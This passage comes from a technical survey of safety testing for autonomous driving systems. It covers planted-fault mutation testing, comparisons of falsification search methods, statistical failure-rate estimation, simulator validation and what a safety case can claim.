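In *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Shin (2026) proposes planting faults in the messages between perception, planning and control. For example, an engineer could delete an obstacle from perception's output between the second and third seconds of a run. If a fault changes the car's steering or braking but causes no safety violation in any test, Shin would treat the tests as inadequate and search for a scenario where the fault does cause one.

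This rule needs an exception for faults within the error budget. With exact distance estimates, the braking car can tolerate a four-frame miss, so no new scenario within the budget's conditions would expose that fault. The engineer should plant a six-frame miss instead. Shin's proposal has no experiments yet, and Shin lists it as an open problem whether tests that catch simple planted faults also catch complicated real ones.

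Planted faults can also reveal a broken monitor. In the replication by Giamattei and colleagues, the random tests that relied on calculated distances registered violations of at most two of the six requirements. Disabling the car's brakes would probably have shown that the monitor was missing collisions.

### Different searches miss different failures

*When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021) compares four search methods on the same control systems, with 30 searches per method and up to 300 simulations per search. The table shows how many of the 30 searches found a violation for each of four controllers of an engine's fuel supply. One controller is conventional, and reinforcement learning produced the other three.

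| Controller | Nelder–Mead | CMA-ES | Simulated annealing | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Learned (PPO) | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned (A2C) | 30 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned (DDPG) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An engineer who used only simulated annealing on the PPO controller would have found no failures in 30 searches, although Nelder–Mead needed only about seven simulations to break it. Across the whole study, each method found no failures in at least one system that another method broke. These systems have no cameras, but there is no obvious reason to expect the methods to agree more on a system with learned perception. Running several methods is therefore worth the extra simulations. Even with four methods, the last row could mean either that the DDPG controller is safe or that they all missed the same failure.

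### The case for a statistical foundation

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that testers of automated vehicles can't yet answer four questions: when to stop, how much risk remains, whether targeted tests improve safety more than ordinary driving does, and how simulator errors affect the result. They propose to measure the probability of failure per scenario,

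θ = Σ θᵢ Opᵢ,

where θᵢ is the probability of failure in scenario type i and Opᵢ is that type's share of real driving.

Suppose low sun accounts for 1% of the braking car's approaches. If 4,000 random low-sun runs produce no failures, low sun contributes at most 7.5 failures per million approaches. This bounds the total failure rate only if the engineer has equally good evidence about the other 99%.

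Zhao and colleagues also argue that targeted tests don't always do more for safety. In an invented example, an engineer has 1,000 tests to run and ten scenario types, and a single fault causes failures in 1% of the cases of one type. The engineer can draw the tests at random from real driving or run 100 of each type.

| That type's share of real driving | Chance that random tests miss the fault | Chance that 100 tests per type miss it |
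|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 37% |

Targeted tests do better than random tests when the dangerous type is rare, and worse when it is common. Faults that often cause failures also matter more. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation, so repairing many of them would barely reduce the risk.

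For simulator errors, Zhao and colleagues suggest checking, at a set confidence level, whether the failure rates in simulation and reality differ by less than a set tolerance. In their worked example, 17 of 500 real runs and 45 of 2,000 simulated runs include a near miss, and the simulator fails the check. After an improvement it passes, and 50,000 more simulated runs give a near-miss rate of 2.7% to 3.0%. But the check allows the real rate to differ from the simulated one by up to 2 percentage points, so this range is a much better estimate for the simulator than for the road, where the measured rate was 3.4%. They acknowledge that the check is weak for rare failures, since a small real sample will usually contain none.

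Later papers have tried to supply parts of the missing foundation, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues do with their measure of mismatch. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, combine set tests of basic driving skills with simulated traffic modelled on recorded driving. They make dangerous encounters more frequent and use importance sampling to recover an unbiased crash rate. However, their formulation varies the movements of vehicles, not the light or the weather, and they define behavioural safety for a system that is working without errors. The crash rate would therefore leave out crashes that happen because low sun blinds the perception network.

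*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines the records that such statistics rely on. A log might show four failures in 50,000 decisions without recording which were missed hazards and which were false alarms. Salako and Muhammad prove bounds for logs with and without this detail, and find that even a deliberately cautious reading of the less detailed log can make the software look safer than the evidence justifies.

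Scenario-based testing is useful for finding faults without any of this, and Zhao and colleagues agree that it is best suited to debugging. They object to treating the number of scenarios passed as a measure of the remaining risk. Betschinske and colleagues likewise found no direct way to convert passed scenarios into an equivalent driving distance, and no method that could fully replace road testing.

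### Evidence after a repair

After developers retrain a network to fix the failures a search found, rerunning the old counterexamples shows only whether those failures are gone. A repair can also make the network worse overall, as one of the TaxiNet repairs did, so the retrained network needs a new search. Zhao and colleagues leave this out of their comparison because they assume that a repair removes a fault without adding new ones.

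To estimate the failure rate, the engineer also needs random tests that nobody has used during development. Once developers have used a set of tests to choose training images or to pick the best of several networks, a good score on that set may only mean that the network suits those tests. If the final set reveals a failure and the developers retrain on it, they need another set.

Even fresh tests are weaker evidence if the developers keep repairing and retesting until one test finds no failures. Suppose a car's failure rate is exactly the 0.00075 limit and ten repairs don't change it. Each new test of 4,000 runs has a 5% chance of finding no failures, so there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten tests will be clean. To keep the overall chance at 5%, the engineer could plan for ten rounds and allow each a 0.5% chance of a clean result, which takes about 7,100 runs per round.

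Starting the evidence from scratch after every update is expensive. Salako and Muhammad describe statistical methods that carry over some evidence from before a change, on the assumption that the change was an improvement. The TaxiNet result is a reason to test that assumption for a retrained network. Developers can also replay recorded sensor data through new software instead of driving the same roads again, but replay can't replace closed-loop tests.

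### What a safety case can claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A guided search that finds no failures can serve as evidence in that argument that the developers looked hard for them, provided they report the search methods, the number of tests and how many planted faults those methods found. A claim about the failure rate needs a separate random sample. For the braking car, the claim might be that the failure rate in the simulator, under the stated distribution of conditions, is below 0.075% with 95% confidence, because 4,000 independent runs of one software version produced no collision.

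The safety case must state which conditions the tests covered, how likely each was and where those probabilities came from. It should also list what the scenario left out, such as night driving and rain, which were missing from the braking car's Scenic program.

The safety case must also give the evidence that the simulator is valid for the failures in question. Comparing simulated braking distances with those measured on a track can support the simulated physics, but not the simulated glare. If the only evidence is that two simulators agree, the safety case should state this.

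The third assumption is the error budget, together with the speed and braking rate the engineer calculated it for. The engineer should check every run for budget violations as well as collisions, because a car can exceed the budget and still stop in time by luck. If a proof covers every case of the controller's model, these checks test the assumption the proof depends on.

Like Peper and colleagues, the engineer can report the probability of safety separately from the confidence that the perception model still applies. If the system moves to a foggier city, only that confidence changes.

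ISO 21448 also requires manufacturers to keep monitoring vehicles after release. If the recorded drives include more low sun than the engineer assumed, the 0.075% no longer applies, and the engineer has to draw a new sample from the corrected distribution.
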